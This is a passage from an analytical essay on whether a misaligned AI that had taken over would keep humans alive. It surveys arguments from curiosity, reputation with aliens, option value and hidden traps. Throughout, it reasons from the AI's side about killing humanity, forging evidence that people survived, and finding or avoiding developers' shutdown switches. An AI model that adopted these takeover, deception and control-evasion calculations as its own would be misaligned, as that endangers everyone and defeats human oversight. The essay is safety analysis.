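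The critic's case is stronger because eight billion people are still only one example of a species that evolved on its own and built an AI. By studying more of them, the AI would learn more about that example but very little about how the next species might differ. Humans can still provide a check on the AI's methods. If it simulates thousands of imaginary species to see what minds evolve, it needs at least one real case to compare them with, and it should be suspicious of a simulation that starts from the conditions of the early Earth and never produces anything like a human. So the AI has good reason to know humans very well, but it could make most of these comparisons with records and emulations.

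A third participant accepted that AIs would study humans for this purpose but expected the work to take up only a tiny share of an interstellar civilization's resources, because each further effort to model aliens would yield fewer insights, "especially actionable insights". Even a tiny share could be enough to keep humans alive, since Christiano estimates that this would take less than a billionth of the civilization's resources. The danger is that the AI may use the research share for something else. Even if humans were an inexhaustible source of clues, as another critic put it, keeping them would have to be a better use of the next unit of resources than anything else the AI could think of. The participants never settled this, and their guesses about how long the study would take ranged from one generation to billions of years.

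### Historical simulations

Turchin connects the study of humans to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilizations in a universe with so many stars. He suggests that an AI trying to solve the puzzle might use humans in simulations of its own ancestors. It could, for instance, run the history of Earth-like worlds many times with small changes and count how often a civilization destroys itself before it can build an AI.

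One of the participants in 2012 thought that any sufficiently powerful AI would run such simulations as a natural part of thinking. The participant started from AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, which makes predictions by weighing every program that could have produced its observations. Real minds can only approximate this, for example by running many random variations of a process and tallying the results. The participant believed that human brains already do something similar, and that a powerful enough AI would apply the method to its own history in enough detail to simulate individual human minds.

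Someone asked what this had to do with whether an AI needs living people, and was told that readers of the forum already knew the case for treating simulated humans as equivalent to living ones. Even if we accept that case, the simulated people need not be copies of anyone. An invented medieval peasant does not emulate anyone who was alive at the takeover, so an AI could fill its computers with simulated history and leave no survivors.

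The AI also wouldn't have to simulate whole people. In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander suggests that it would use a cruder version if that took fewer resources, like the citizens in the video game SimCity, who have only a set of preferences about traffic. That seems right for many questions. An AI studying how plagues affect empires can probably leave out each peasant's private thoughts. Studying why a civilization built AI despite its own warnings might require detailed minds, because so much would depend on the reasoning of a few people. Scans of those people would be very useful for such simulations, and the AI could take them just once.

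### Musk's case for a curious AI

In all these arguments the AI wants knowledge as a means to something else, but Elon Musk proposed building an AI that would want knowledge for its own sake. When he introduced his AI company, xAI, in July 2023, he said he would pause work on superintelligence if he could, but that a pause didn't seem realistic. The best alternative he could think of was a "maximally curious" and "maximally truth-seeking" AI.

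He thought such an AI would be friendly because, as Fortune (2023) quoted him, "to a superintelligence, humanity is much more interesting than not humanity." He argued that all the planets, moons and asteroids of the Solar System combined are probably less interesting than humanity. He preferred curiosity to a programmed morality because someone would have to decide whose morality to program. He also worried that an AI trained to be good might flip into its opposite. Alexander doubts that such flips are common, and points out that a curious AI could also flip, into one that prefers boring moon rocks to people.

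Musk was still making the argument in early 2026. According to *Why Elon Musk believes guardrails or kill switches won't save humanity*, in The News, he called maximally curious AI the safest kind and described humans as more interesting data points than gas, dust and asteroids.

An AI of this sort would value knowledge for its own sake, but it would still value people only as a source of knowledge. Unlike the gold-seeking AI, it would have a reason to study people even if no decision depended on what it learned. But it could still get its knowledge from substitutes. Alexander notes that scientists are often curious about fruit flies, and that the flies usually fare badly. An AI might dissect a few thousand humans to learn the basic principles and then switch to simulations. He predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, destroy the originals because they were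 inconvenient, use the scans to study the general principles of intelligent life, and then move on to minds of its own design.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares object to the comparison with asteroids. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, part of the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that even an AI driven to seek interesting things could find far more interesting uses for the matter and energy that humans take up. It might build other minds to study, but on almost any set of values, the most fascinating possible minds would not be human. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, they similarly argue that an AI that cared about truth above all else would be lethal, because happy, healthy, free humans are not an efficient way to produce truths.

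Their objection is very convincing for an AI that simply adds up interest, because it would put everything into whatever scores highest, like the man in the earlier example who prefers peaches and never chooses apples. The objection works less well for an AI that tires of repetition. After building a quadrillion minds, such an AI might learn less from the next one than from the only species that evolved intelligence without a designer. Humans would only have to be more interesting than the least interesting project the AI would otherwise pursue, and since they need so few resources, that project might be very dull. But a small population, or perhaps a recording, could be enough to satisfy the AI's taste for variety.

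Turchin reports that the artist George Widener draws complex pictures out of digits, which Widener thinks only a future AI will be able to solve. Widener hopes the AI will want to preserve humans for entertainment. But an AI could keep the finished pictures without keeping the artist. To have a reason to keep him alive, it would have to want more pictures and expect that it couldn't make equally good ones itself.

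### Whether anyone could build one

Alexander also thinks that Musk could not get the AI he was asking for. Developers train an AI by rewarding some actions and punishing others, and many different goals can lead to the same rewarded actions. An AI that uncovers lost Mayan cities and sends probes to the moons of Neptune would seem curious. Yet its real goal might be to know the position of every atom in the Solar System, and it could do that best by destroying the Solar System, because there would then be no atoms left to locate. Or it might be curious only about things that already exist, and forbid people to have children because children would make the world more complicated.

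Formal definitions of curiosity have a similar problem. Suppose developers measure how interesting an object is by its complexity, meaning the length of the shortest description that specifies it exactly. Humans would then score above moon rocks, as Musk wants, but random noise would score higher still because it has no patterns that allow a shorter description. An AI with this goal might replace people with static. Alexander calls the example exaggerated, but he suspects that most formal definitions would give an extremely high score to something people find very dull. Another critique, *Maximal Curiousity is Not Useful*, concludes that maximal curiosity is about as hard to achieve as alignment with human values, and would not lead to a good outcome even if achieved.

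A misaligned AI might also become curious by accident, because its training rewarded it for research. Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect this. Chess programs win without the dedication and drive to win that human players rely on, and a superintelligence could likewise investigate the world and test hypotheses without any fondness for discovery. If they are right, an AI that takes over will want information only as far as it is useful, and the gold-seeking AI is the better model. Alexander also speculates that the goals closest to a benign curiosity are unusually bad ones to give an AI by mistake.

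The record of xAI's chatbot, Grok, gives some support to his argument about training. Yudkowsky and Soares recount that in 2025, after xAI instructed Grok not to shy away from well-substantiated politically incorrect claims, the chatbot called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. Musk described Grok as "too eager to please and be manipulated", complained that changing its instructions had not fixed the deeper problems, and proposed training new versions on cleaner data. We can learn little from a chatbot's outbursts about what a superintelligence would want, but they do show that xAI could not reliably get even the behavior it asked for.

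Musk may be relying less on the claim that a curious AI would keep humans. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) writes that the interview gave him the impression that Musk was not so concerned about whether humans survive, provided that the AIs are conscious and intelligent. This is a harsh critic's summary, not a quotation. Mowshowitz also reports that xAI's former safety team has left and that Musk responded that safety is everyone's job there.

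Freedom Bunker's *Elon Musk Makes Unsettling Prediction About The Future Of God* (2026) summarizes an interview Musk gave to Tablet Magazine in December 2026. He said he wanted to give AI American values such as freedom of action and thought, and acknowledged that these values are not shared worldwide. In 2023 he had favored curiosity, partly because it seemed to avoid choosing whose values to use. An AI that valued people's freedom for its own sake would have a reason to leave them alive, however much it already knew about them.

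## Testing the reputation motive

An AI that expects to meet aliens may care how they will judge it. They may look at how it treated the people who made it. If their judgment affects how they deal with the AI, it could gain by sparing people even when it has nothing left to learn from them.

### How a good record would pay

Miller and his co-authors make this argument in their 2023 letter, and *Why ASI Might Preserve Its Progenitors* develops it at greater length. It runs as follows:

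1. The AI may one day meet a power that it cannot dominate, such as an alien civilization or an AI that aliens built.
2. That power will not know whether it can trust the AI, so it will treat the AI's conduct toward its makers as evidence.
3. An AI with a good record will get better terms, such as trade, a peaceful border or a place in an alliance. An AI that killed its makers may be shut out or attacked.
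4. Sparing people takes so few resources that even a small chance of better terms makes it good insurance.

The motive could apply even if no aliens exist, as long as the AI is unsure whether they do, where they are and how they reason. The 2026 post emphasizes the chance of meeting an alien AI that is loyal to its own makers and might punish an AI that had killed its makers. The 2023 letter adds that humans could serve as ambassadors, whose presence would show the AI's respect for biological life.

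The letter also suggests that aliens may already be watching Earth. Life is still here, so these aliens evidently don't object to it, but they might object to an AI that replaced it with paperclips. This would be the most urgent form of the motive, because punishment could come at once. But aliens who wanted to keep the universe as it is would presumably also object to an AI that dismantled the planets, even if it kept a few thousand people alive in a shelter.

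### When an AI might meet aliens

The 2026 post takes its picture of future contact from the "grabby aliens" model, which the economist Robin Hanson, Daniel Martin and colleagues (2021) set out in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. The model starts from the puzzle of why humans appeared so early. It assumes that life has to pass through several "hard steps" to reach our level, each of which would usually take far longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance that a planet completes *n* steps within a time *T* then rises as *T* to the power *n*. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is about a million times as likely to produce a civilization. Small stars can burn for trillions of years, so most civilizations should appear on their planets in the far future. Hanson and colleagues calculate that over 99% of advanced life should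 appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

They explain our early arrival by proposing a deadline. Some civilizations, which they call grabby, spread through space at a common speed, visibly change the regions they control and hold them until another grabby civilization takes over. Nothing like humanity can arise inside those regions, so a civilization that finds itself in empty space, as we do, must have appeared before the space filled up.

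Hanson and colleagues estimate the model's three unknowns from evidence. They estimate the number of hard steps from Earth's history, using a middle value of six and a plausible range of three to twelve. They estimate the rate at which grabby civilizations appear by treating the present as a typical date for one to begin. They estimate how fast these civilizations expand from the fact that we see none in the sky. Most alien regions would look larger than the full Moon if we could see them, so we would have noticed them unless the civilizations spread so fast that they reach a place soon after their light does. The paper concludes that they expand at more than half the speed of light.

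On these estimates, grabby civilizations already control 40–50% of the universe, and an AI that expanded from Earth would meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. With six hard steps and expansion at half the speed of light, there is a 1% chance of a meeting within 19 million years, a 25% chance within 488 million and a 75% chance within 2.2 billion. With twelve steps and expansion at three-quarters of the speed of light, those times fall to 6 million, 188 million and 882 million years. Each civilization would end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, so the AI could well meet an equal, but it could also meet a much smaller civilization whose good opinion it didn't need.

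The model supports only the first step of the reputation argument. Hanson and colleagues assume nothing about what happens after civilizations meet, and they mention both fighting and peaceful borders as possibilities.

Critics also dispute the model's foundations. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) questions whether hard steps are needed to explain when humans appeared, and proposes an alternative in which evolution was more likely to produce beings like us, though it does not claim to have falsified the hard-steps model. If the alternative is right, our arrival looks less surprisingly early, which weakens one of the main reasons to believe in grabby aliens. Aliens might still exist, and could even be more common, but we would know less about when to expect them.

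*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) challenges the assumption that expanding civilizations are easy to see. If they are hard to see, we can infer little about their speed from not seeing any, as Hanson and colleagues acknowledge, and one could be much closer than the model predicts.

The astronomer David Kipping makes an argument without hard steps in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026). He supposes that occasionally a galaxy launches something, such as self-copying probes, that spreads and makes regions uninhabitable. At a tenth of the speed of light, the probes would have filled half the universe by now if about one galaxy in a million had ever launched them. At nearly the speed of light, one galaxy in a billion would be enough. So either such launches are extremely rare or we live in one of the remaining gaps.

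Choosing between those possibilities depends on what we can infer from our own existence, which philosophers have not settled. One rule favors theories on which there are more observers like us, and Kipping calculates that in his model it favors a universe that is about 63% full. Another rule is to reason as if we were a random sample of the observers who actually exist, and he thinks we can learn little from it about how full the universe is. In the grabby aliens model, the first rule makes it almost certain that an AI from Earth could meet other expanding civilizations, while the second can make it more likely that the AI never would. A superintelligence might find a better answer, but it would have some reason to prepare for contact until it had ruled it out.

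### What the record must be worth

An AI that thinks only about its reputation should spare people if

*chance of the meeting × gain from a good record > cost of sparing people*

The strength of the reputation motive depends on how likely the AI is to meet a power that it cannot dominate and that would draw conclusions from how the AI treated its makers. It also depends on how much better the AI's terms with that power would be if it had a good record rather than a bad one.

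Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI sees a 1% chance of meeting a power it cannot dominate, that one such power in a thousand would reward restraint, and that the reward would be worth a ten-thousandth of the AI's resources. The expected gain is then one billionth of its resources. If sparing people delays the AI by a month, and the delay loses it one part in 60 billion of those resources, the expected gain is 60 times the loss.

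Now suppose that some powers prefer ruthlessness and would give an equal reward to an AI that had killed its makers. The AI has to subtract the expected reward for killing them from the expected reward for sparing them. The table keeps the 1% chance of a meeting and the size of the reward, and assumes that all other powers don't care what the AI did to its makers.

| Powers that reward restraint | Powers that reward ruthlessness | Expected gain from sparing people | Multiple of the cost |
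|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | None | 1 billionth | 60 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | Half a billionth | 30 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Nothing | 0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | None | 1 hundred-billionth | 0.6 |

The more powers are indifferent, the less the AI gains by sparing people, and if almost all of them are, it no longer has enough reason to do so. Ruthless powers can turn the gain into a loss. Because sparing people takes so few resources, the outcome depends mostly on whether the AI expects ruthless powers to matter more than those that would reward it for sparing people, even if it expects both kinds to be rare.

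A ruthless power could plausibly exist. *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* supposes that most aliens will be AIs, and advises an AI that has turned on its makers to ally with others that have done the same. Such AIs might distrust a newcomer that had been gentle with its makers, because it might side with biological species against them. But even ruthless agents usually want partners who won't turn on them, so there is some reason to expect more rewards for restraint than for ruthlessness, provided that sparing people shows an AI will keep its bargains.

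A good record also has to be useful to the AI. If civilizations can easily defend their borders, they have little to fear from an untrustworthy neighbor, though they may still want to trade. But if attack is easy, trust matters far more, and a wary power would want better evidence than an account of events hundreds of millions of years earlier.

The delay matters to the AI too. If it discounts the future by just one part in 100 million a year, a benefit 500 million years away keeps less than 1% of its value, and the first row's gain is smaller than what the AI gives up by keeping humans alive. The AI would also have to keep people alive, or keep convincing evidence that it had, for roughly as long as animals with backbones have existed.

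An AI with neighbors also loses more by waiting, because they take the galaxies it is too late to claim. Suppose, as a rough example that ignores the expansion of the universe, that two civilizations start at the same time and meet halfway after a billion years. If one of them had waited a month, it would have ended up with about one part in 8 billion less space, which is over seven times the loss at Ord's rate. That is still very little, and an AI that was sure of meeting a neighbor would also have a hundred times as much to gain as one that put the chance at 1%.

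### What a cheap act can prove

Sparing people takes few of the AI's resources, which makes it attractive as insurance but weaker as evidence of good character. *Why ASI Might Preserve Its Progenitors* concedes that a philanthropist may happily give away a tiny fraction of a fortune for the sake of a good name. An act is evidence of good character only if agents with good character are more likely to do it, and an untrustworthy AI will also spare people if doing so is an easy way to insure itself.

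Suppose an alien observer thinks the AI is as likely to be trustworthy as not, and expects 99% of trustworthy AIs and 90% of untrustworthy ones to spare their makers. The observer's estimate of the probability that the AI is trustworthy would rise only from 50% to about 52% if it learned that the AI had spared people, but would fall to about 9% if it learned that the AI had killed them. So an AI might get almost no credit for sparing people and still have good reason not to kill them.

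However, the penalty depends on what the observer expects trustworthy AIs to do. Honest people exterminate termites, and nobody expects them to cheat their business partners as a result. If trustworthy AIs commonly kill their makers the way people kill termites, an observer learns little from such a killing about how an AI treats its equals. The 2026 post suggests that sparing one's makers could become a stable strategy among AIs, which would penalize those that break the norm. But civilizations that had never communicated would each have to arrive at the same norm, and a rule against breaking promises seems at least as natural as one against killing one's makers.

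The post suggests that an AI could send a stronger signal by treating people much more generously than it had to. Generosity separates good partners from bad ones only if bad ones find it harder to be generous. Two AIs that care nothing for humans lose the same amount by giving them a galaxy, even if only one plans to betray its neighbors. The gift could still show patience, since a short-sighted AI would not give up that much so early for such a distant benefit. Patience is useful in a partner because a patient AI has more to lose if it cheats and other powers stop dealing with it.

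### Faked evidence

An AI might instead kill everyone and fabricate evidence that they were well. The 2026 post relays a friend's suggestion that it could alter people's brains so they smiled for the cameras. Or it could store human genomes and grow a new population shortly before the aliens arrived. If aliens expect such tricks, they may not ask about an AI's makers, and then no AI would improve its reputation by keeping its makers alive.

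The post's author has no strong reply, but points out that an AI that really had kept its makers alive would want to prove it, and might welcome inspectors or build durable records. Miller and his co-authors suggest that aliens could tell survivors from recent copies if they had picked up signals from Earth or had been watching it. This is possible in principle, because an AI cannot overtake light that has already left Earth. But old broadcasts would show only that humans had once existed. To learn what happened to them, the aliens would need to see, from very far away, what the AI did during and after its takeover.

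The risk of getting caught does give an honest record some advantage. In the first row of the table, a good record is worth 60 times the month's delay. If forging the evidence took almost no resources, and getting caught only lost the AI that gain, the AI would do better to forge it if it thought the chance of discovery was below about 1.7%. Stiffer punishment for lying would lower that threshold. A superintelligence with hundreds of millions of years to prepare might well be that confident, although it would be trying to fool something that might be just as intelligent.

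### Inspecting the code

In the online material for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs may not need to judge one another by their histories. An AI might be able to inspect another's mind to see whether it plans to steal. If that is hard, AIs might redesign themselves so that others can easily see they are trustworthy, or two AIs might jointly oversee the building of a third that both trust to act for them.

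The 2026 post replies that it is dangerous for an AI to let a stranger inspect its mind. The stranger may be more advanced and could find weaknesses to exploit while pretending to be trustworthy. A population of living humans gives outsiders something to examine without exposing the AI itself.

This is a reasonable objection to mutual inspection. It is weaker against building a third AI, since neither side would have to reveal its whole mind, though they would still have to agree on a design that neither could corrupt. Even without inspection, the AI's treatment of people in the 21st century would mainly be evidence about a much earlier version of it, since it might have rewritten itself many times before meeting the aliens.

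If inspection does work, an alien that looked inside the AI could also find that it had kept people alive in order to seem trustworthy. Sparing them might show that the AI plans ahead, but the alien would already know that from the inspection, along with everything else the record was supposed to reveal. The AI would then benefit from having spared people only if the alien valued their survival for its own sake.

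### Caring about humans in particular

In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from Redwood Research, one reader put a joint probability of 5–10% on AIs sparing people in order to trade with aliens, including through acausal trade. The reader doubted that ordinary kindness in the aliens would be enough, and argued that an alien that wanted as much happiness as possible could create a trillion happy beings elsewhere and not miss humanity. The AI would gain from sparing humans only if enough aliens would regret losing them no matter how many other happy beings existed.

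Greenblatt thinks most powers may well have better uses for their resources than rescuing humans, but he argues that even a tiny fraction of them could be enough if each spent a reasonable share of what it had. He also thinks it very likely that some powerful beings care about such rescues, since other species may have handled their own AIs more competently than we did. Aliens who had kept control of their AIs might take a special interest in the fate of other species that built AI. His argument is stronger because keeping humans alive would take few resources, so a power would not have to care very much to offer the AI more than it would gain by using those resources for something else.

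Miller and his co-authors raise the more specific concern that humans could have distant relatives who would resent their destruction, if life began on another planet and spread to Earth and elsewhere. But if only simple life spread, those relatives would be no closer to humans than bacteria are, and it is hard to see why they would feel much kinship.

The reader's objection applies to aliens that would offer the AI something in exchange for keeping humans alive, but not to aliens that only want to know whether the AI is dangerous. Those aliens can learn from how it treats humans without caring about humans themselves. They might not learn much, though. The 2026 post compares humanity's likely standing in such negotiations to that of animals in relations between countries. For example, Australia objects to Japanese whaling but still trades heavily with Japan.

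### Selling brain scans

An alien that does care about humans might buy them. Soares describes how an AI that wanted only paperclips could gain from this. While killing everyone, it would scan their brains and store the scans in case it met an advanced civilization that would trade paperclips for them. Friendly aliens might agree, then run the scans and give the people a small part of their territory to live in. Soares thinks humans might do the same if they had built a friendly AI and came across another AI that had wiped out its makers.

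He does not count this as a bargain between humans and the AI. Humanity would have lost its own part of the universe and relied on the competence and compassion of strangers, and nobody would have survived if no buyer had appeared.

An AI with a reputation to protect wants to keep people alive because killing them would count against it. If an AI only wants to sell scans of people, it can kill them once it has scans that buyers will accept, and it loses nothing unless buyers would pay more for living humans. The prospect of payment could therefore help explain why an AI would save information about people, but not why it would keep them alive.

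Aliens who thought ahead might pay only for people who had been kept alive, because buying scans of people an AI had killed would give other AIs that expect such buyers an incentive to kill and scan their makers. But a compassionate alien dealing with an AI that had already killed everyone would be tempted to buy the scans anyway, since refusing would leave those people dead. A policy of refusing would therefore do little to deter an AI that predicted this, unless the aliens had some way to bind themselves to it.

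### Other AIs on Earth

Other AIs, and not only aliens, might judge an AI that seized power. If several AIs share power on Earth, each will have reason to check whether the others respect agreements and property. Miller and his co-authors warn that an AI that kills humans and takes their possessions may look like a thief to the rest and lose the benefits of trade. They add that a hidden AI loyal to humans might make trouble for any AI that killed people. Other AIs would be much easier to observe than aliens, and their reactions would matter within years or even days.

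Someone who answered the letter in the role of an AI asked why other AIs would trust it any less in their dealings with it. The AI might also merge goals with them instead of trading. People have often respected the property only of those they considered equals. In the late 19th century, for example, European governments negotiated with one another over territory in Africa while taking it from the people who lived there.

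Humans would be better protected if the AIs differed widely in power. A weak AI might worry that it would be next once stronger AIs had dispossessed humans, and so defend a rule that covered everyone. But AIs that have taken over have already shown what they will do to the weak, so it's unclear whether an AI that also killed people would alarm the others much more. It might if the AIs had agreed among themselves to leave people alive.

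### Successor AIs

An AI that spreads across the galaxy will need to create other AIs to act for it. The 2023 letter points out that orders cannot travel faster than light, so distant AIs may develop goals of their own and become a threat. If the first AI spares humans, it sets an example of sparing one's creators, which the AIs it creates may follow.

But an AI has more direct ways to protect itself. It can choose its successors' goals and test them before it sends them out, and it presumably understands AI design better than its human makers did. *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* proposes sending ships on a continuous circuit between neighboring stars, perhaps once a decade or century, to deliver instructions and put down any rebellion.

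A successor that had escaped these controls would have little reason to follow the example. Its creator might have spared humans because they were harmless and needed almost nothing, but the creator would be powerful and hold resources that the successor wanted. The creator could also decide what its successors learned about history, so if it thought the example useful, it could kill everyone and tell its successors that humans were doing well. A successor that visited Earth might find out the truth.

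## Testing the motive to hedge against its own mistakes

A good reputation helps an AI only if somebody else is judging it. An AI that never expected to meet another mind could still have a reason to leave people alive, because it might be wrong about something that matters to it. If it kills them and later finds that it needed them, it may have no remedy, whereas it can probably still kill them later if it decides that sparing them was a mistake.

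### Option value

Economists worked out this reasoning for wilderness. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considered land that its owner can develop now or later but can never restore. If the owner expects to learn more about the wild land's value, waiting has an extra benefit, which economists call option value. *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation* (Fisher and Krutilla, 1983) extended the argument to endangered species, most of which biologists had not yet discovered. Nobody can predict which of them will yield a medicine or a better crop, and extinction ends the chance of finding out.

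Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, set out the theory with two periods. An AI that has taken over can likewise kill everyone now, or wait, learn something, and then decide. For such an AI,

*option value = expected value of waiting if it will learn more − expected value of waiting if it won't*

Suppose, in invented units, that killing everyone now gains the AI 1 unit in the first period, because it no longer has to work around them. In the second period, having no people around is worth 10 units. Having people around is worth 500 units if they have some use that the AI can't yet foresee, and nothing if they are useless. The AI thinks it is 99% likely that they are useless, so keeping them is worth 5 units on average, compared with a total of 11 for killing them now. An AI that expected to learn nothing would therefore kill them.

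| What the AI does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Kills everyone now | 1 + 10 = 11 |
| Waits, learns nothing, then kills everyone | 10 |
| Waits, learns whether people are useful, then decides | 99% of 10 + 1% of 500 = 14.9 |

The option value is 4.9 units. Waiting loses the AI only 1 unit in the first period, so it should wait, even though it is 99% sure it will end up killing everyone.

Fisher and Hanemann illustrate the theory with a remote part of Mexico where botanists had found a wild, perennial relative of corn. In their partly hypothetical figures, developing the land was expected to bring $3.1 billion in future benefits, and preserving it less than $0.8 billion. But the chance to learn whether the plant was valuable gave preservation an option value of $328 million. Developing the land at once made sense only if the immediate benefits exceeded those of preservation by more than that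 amount.

Miller and his co-authors use the same reasoning in their 2023 letter. They tell the AI that if it plans to turn whole planets into computers, it should expect to know far more later, so it should keep its options open.

### When waiting is worth nothing

Option value requires uncertainty, an act that the AI can't undo, and a chance to learn more before acting. The OECD gives the same conditions in its account of cost-benefit analysis. If any one condition is missing, the option value is zero. An AI gains nothing by waiting if it will never find out whether people are useful, or if nothing it could learn would change its decision, as when the best possible use for people is worth only 9 units.

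The AI might also be able to undo the killing. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that reversibility is a matter of degree. Suppose the AI in the example could store everyone's brain scans, kill everyone now, and recreate them if they turned out to be useful. If the recreated people were just as useful as the originals and storing the scans used almost no resources, the AI would do better to kill everyone now as long as recreating them used less than 100 units. It would gain 1 unit for certain by not waiting, and there would be only a 1% chance that it needed to recreate them.

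Fisher and Hanemann also assume that the owner learns about the land without having to develop it. The AI's position would differ if it had to build over the Earth to become smart enough to answer its questions. But an AI with access to other planets could build its computers there first.

Turchin argues that doubts about killing people should count for more than doubts about sparing them, because an AI that spares people can change its mind, while killing them removes half of its possible futures. That would be right if people were harmless, but the AI also could not undo its own destruction by a rival that people built. If everything else that the AI in the example hopes to achieve is worth a million units, a chance of about one in 250,000 that people would ruin its plans while it waits would cancel the 3.9 units it gains by waiting.

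### Mistakes about its own goals

An AI could be wrong about what it wants. Miller and his co-authors suggest that its training might have altered its goals in ways it doesn't fully understand. It might also have hidden part of its goals from itself. An AI that hated seeing a certain word, for example, might erase its knowledge of this so that no enemy could discover the aversion and use it for blackmail. Miller and his co-authors ask the AI not to kill anyone until it is extremely confident that it understands itself.

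Turchin goes further and tells the AI that its creators know the correct version of its goals, which it will never learn if it kills them. He adds that it should find ways to extend their lives and should not tamper with their minds, since that might damage what they know.

This motive should apply only to an AI that wants to do what its creators intended. Suppose developers meant to build an AI that cures diseases, but training left it wanting paperclips. If it asks them about its goals, they will say they wanted it to cure diseases, and it will still want paperclips. The best evidence of what it wants is in its own workings, which it may understand better than they do. Even an AI that needed to know its creators' intentions could learn them from a few thousand people, or from scans of those people.

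The argument works better for an AI whose goals are unsettled. Training might leave it with conflicting preferences that it expects to sort out by thinking about them. If it saw a small chance of concluding that it cared about people, killing them first could be a mistake by its own standards. But it would have to regard that conclusion as a discovery about what it had wanted all along. If it regarded the conclusion as a change in its goals, it would have a reason to prevent the change.

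### A moral truth it has yet to find

Miller and his co-authors also raise the possibility that science or mathematics could uncover a universal morality under which biological life might have value. An AI that discovered this morality after killing everyone might regret what it had done.

To hedge against this, the AI has to think that such a morality might exist, that it would forbid killing people, and that the AI would act on it. The last condition is the hardest to meet. An AI that wanted only paperclips could prove that killing people was wrong and still do it. The letter's suggestion that an AI without feelings should give its own preferences less weight than ours has the same weakness, since it would persuade only an AI that already cares about what deserves weight.

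Still, even a remote possibility could be enough. As an illustration, if the AI gave each of the three conditions a 1% chance, all of them would hold with a probability of one in a million. If in that case it would give up a thousandth of its resources to have avoided the mistake, the hedge is worth a billionth of its resources, or 60 times what it loses by waiting a month. The AI would also have to subtract the weight it gives to moral theories under which it should get rid of people, perhaps to make room for much happier beings.

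Stored scans are a poor hedge against a moral mistake. If killing people was wrong, bringing back copies of them later may not make it right. Turchin similarly argues that an AI can't undo extreme suffering, because it can't act on the past. An AI that took morality seriously would therefore have more reason to keep people alive than one that only thought it might need them later.

### A hidden trap

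The AI might also be wrong to think it has won. Miller and his co-authors warn that its developers may have hidden code in it that will harm it if it turns on people. Humans have written about treacherous machines for a long time, so a few farsighted developers may have prepared for one. Armies have often pretended to retreat to draw an enemy into a reckless attack, and the developers' apparent carelessness could be a similar trick.

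Turchin proposes that developers install secret switches that shut an AI down when it first thinks about rebelling. An AI that searched for such a switch might set it off, so even an AI without one could never safely check for one. An AI that suspected its world was a simulated test would have a similar worry.

Even a one-in-a-billion chance that killing everyone would set off a fatal trap would outweigh a month's delay. But the trap has to react to killing, not just to disobedience. A switch that detects rebellion should shut the AI down before it takes over, so an AI that has already succeeded has good evidence that it has no such working switch. It can look for other traps by studying copies of its code on isolated machines, or design a successor from scratch and leave out anything it doesn't understand.

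The warning could also backfire, because if certain people know how to set off a trap, the AI has a reason to kill them first. Turchin concedes that an AI that obeyed because of his warning would not have thought much about disobedience and would be "rather clueless" about it.

### Blind spots

*Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don’t Turn Off the Simulation*, a later letter by Miller and Turchin, suggests that humans could catch errors that a superintelligence can't see in itself. Training a model to avoid offensive subjects may leave it unable to think clearly about them, and randomness in training may leave other gaps. Researchers found in 2022 that Go programs like AlphaZero, which play better than any human, could blunder when someone added one or two meaningless stones to the board. One of the letter's writers had a stroke and felt that his thinking was unaffected, but he still asked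 relatives to watch for lapses he might not notice.

His relatives could help because they were about as intelligent as he was and knew how he normally behaved. People checking a superintelligence couldn't follow most of its reasoning. They might notice an absurd result, as a beginner may notice a terrible move by a Go champion, but they would also report many sound decisions as mistakes. The letter proposes that the AI enhance human minds so that people can check it better, but this would also make them more dangerous.

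The AI could instead ask another AI, built on different principles, to check its work. The second AI would understand more than humans do, but it might also be capable of seizing power, so an AI worried about rivals might prefer weaker checkers such as unenhanced humans. But it could emulate those humans and run the emulations only when it wanted a second opinion. Biological humans would be better checkers only if the blind spot they were meant to catch had also led the AI to build its emulations badly.

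### People as a backup

In the 2012 LessWrong discussion, James Miller described an interview with the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Vinge compared life to tangled computer code, in which it is very hard to find every part that depends on another. An AI that removed people might therefore break something it relied on. Vinge also said that if all the machines disappeared, people would build up to a singularity (a runaway growth of machine intelligence) again, because that is in our nature. Keeping people alive would then give the AI a kind of backup.

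But a backup is useful to an AI only if it restores what the AI wants. An AI that wants paperclips gains nothing if its machines fail and humans spend a century building an AI that wants something else. It would have to leave behind a copy of itself, or instructions for rebuilding it, and people able and willing to use them. People who remembered the takeover would probably refuse, so the AI might need to mislead them or make their lives depend on its return.

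*You are Underestimating The Likelihood That Convergent Instrumental Subgoals Lead to Aligned AGI* gives a more practical version of the argument. Its author, who had worked on hardware for Google's data centers, says that most people underestimate how often computers break and how long the supply chain for repairing them is. No AI can predict a chaotic world far ahead, so it might protect itself by keeping humans, whose intelligence has "very different risk profiles". The pseudonymous A. Nobody similarly imagines that people could repair an AI's equipment if a solar flare or a worldwide malfunction disabled its robots.

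An AI that still depended on human power-station workers would be foolish to kill them. Turchin argues that this dependence protects people for as long as they can threaten the AI, because by the time it can run without them, they may no longer be able to harm it. But the AI can build robots to replace them. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, responded that the data-center argument counted against suddenly killing humans but not against "gradually automating away all humans". Another reader noted that the parts of a computer that fail first, such as fans and spinning disks, are mostly easier to make than the chips. By keeping spare drives switched off and storing extra copies of its data, an AI could run for perhaps a decade while it built its own factories.

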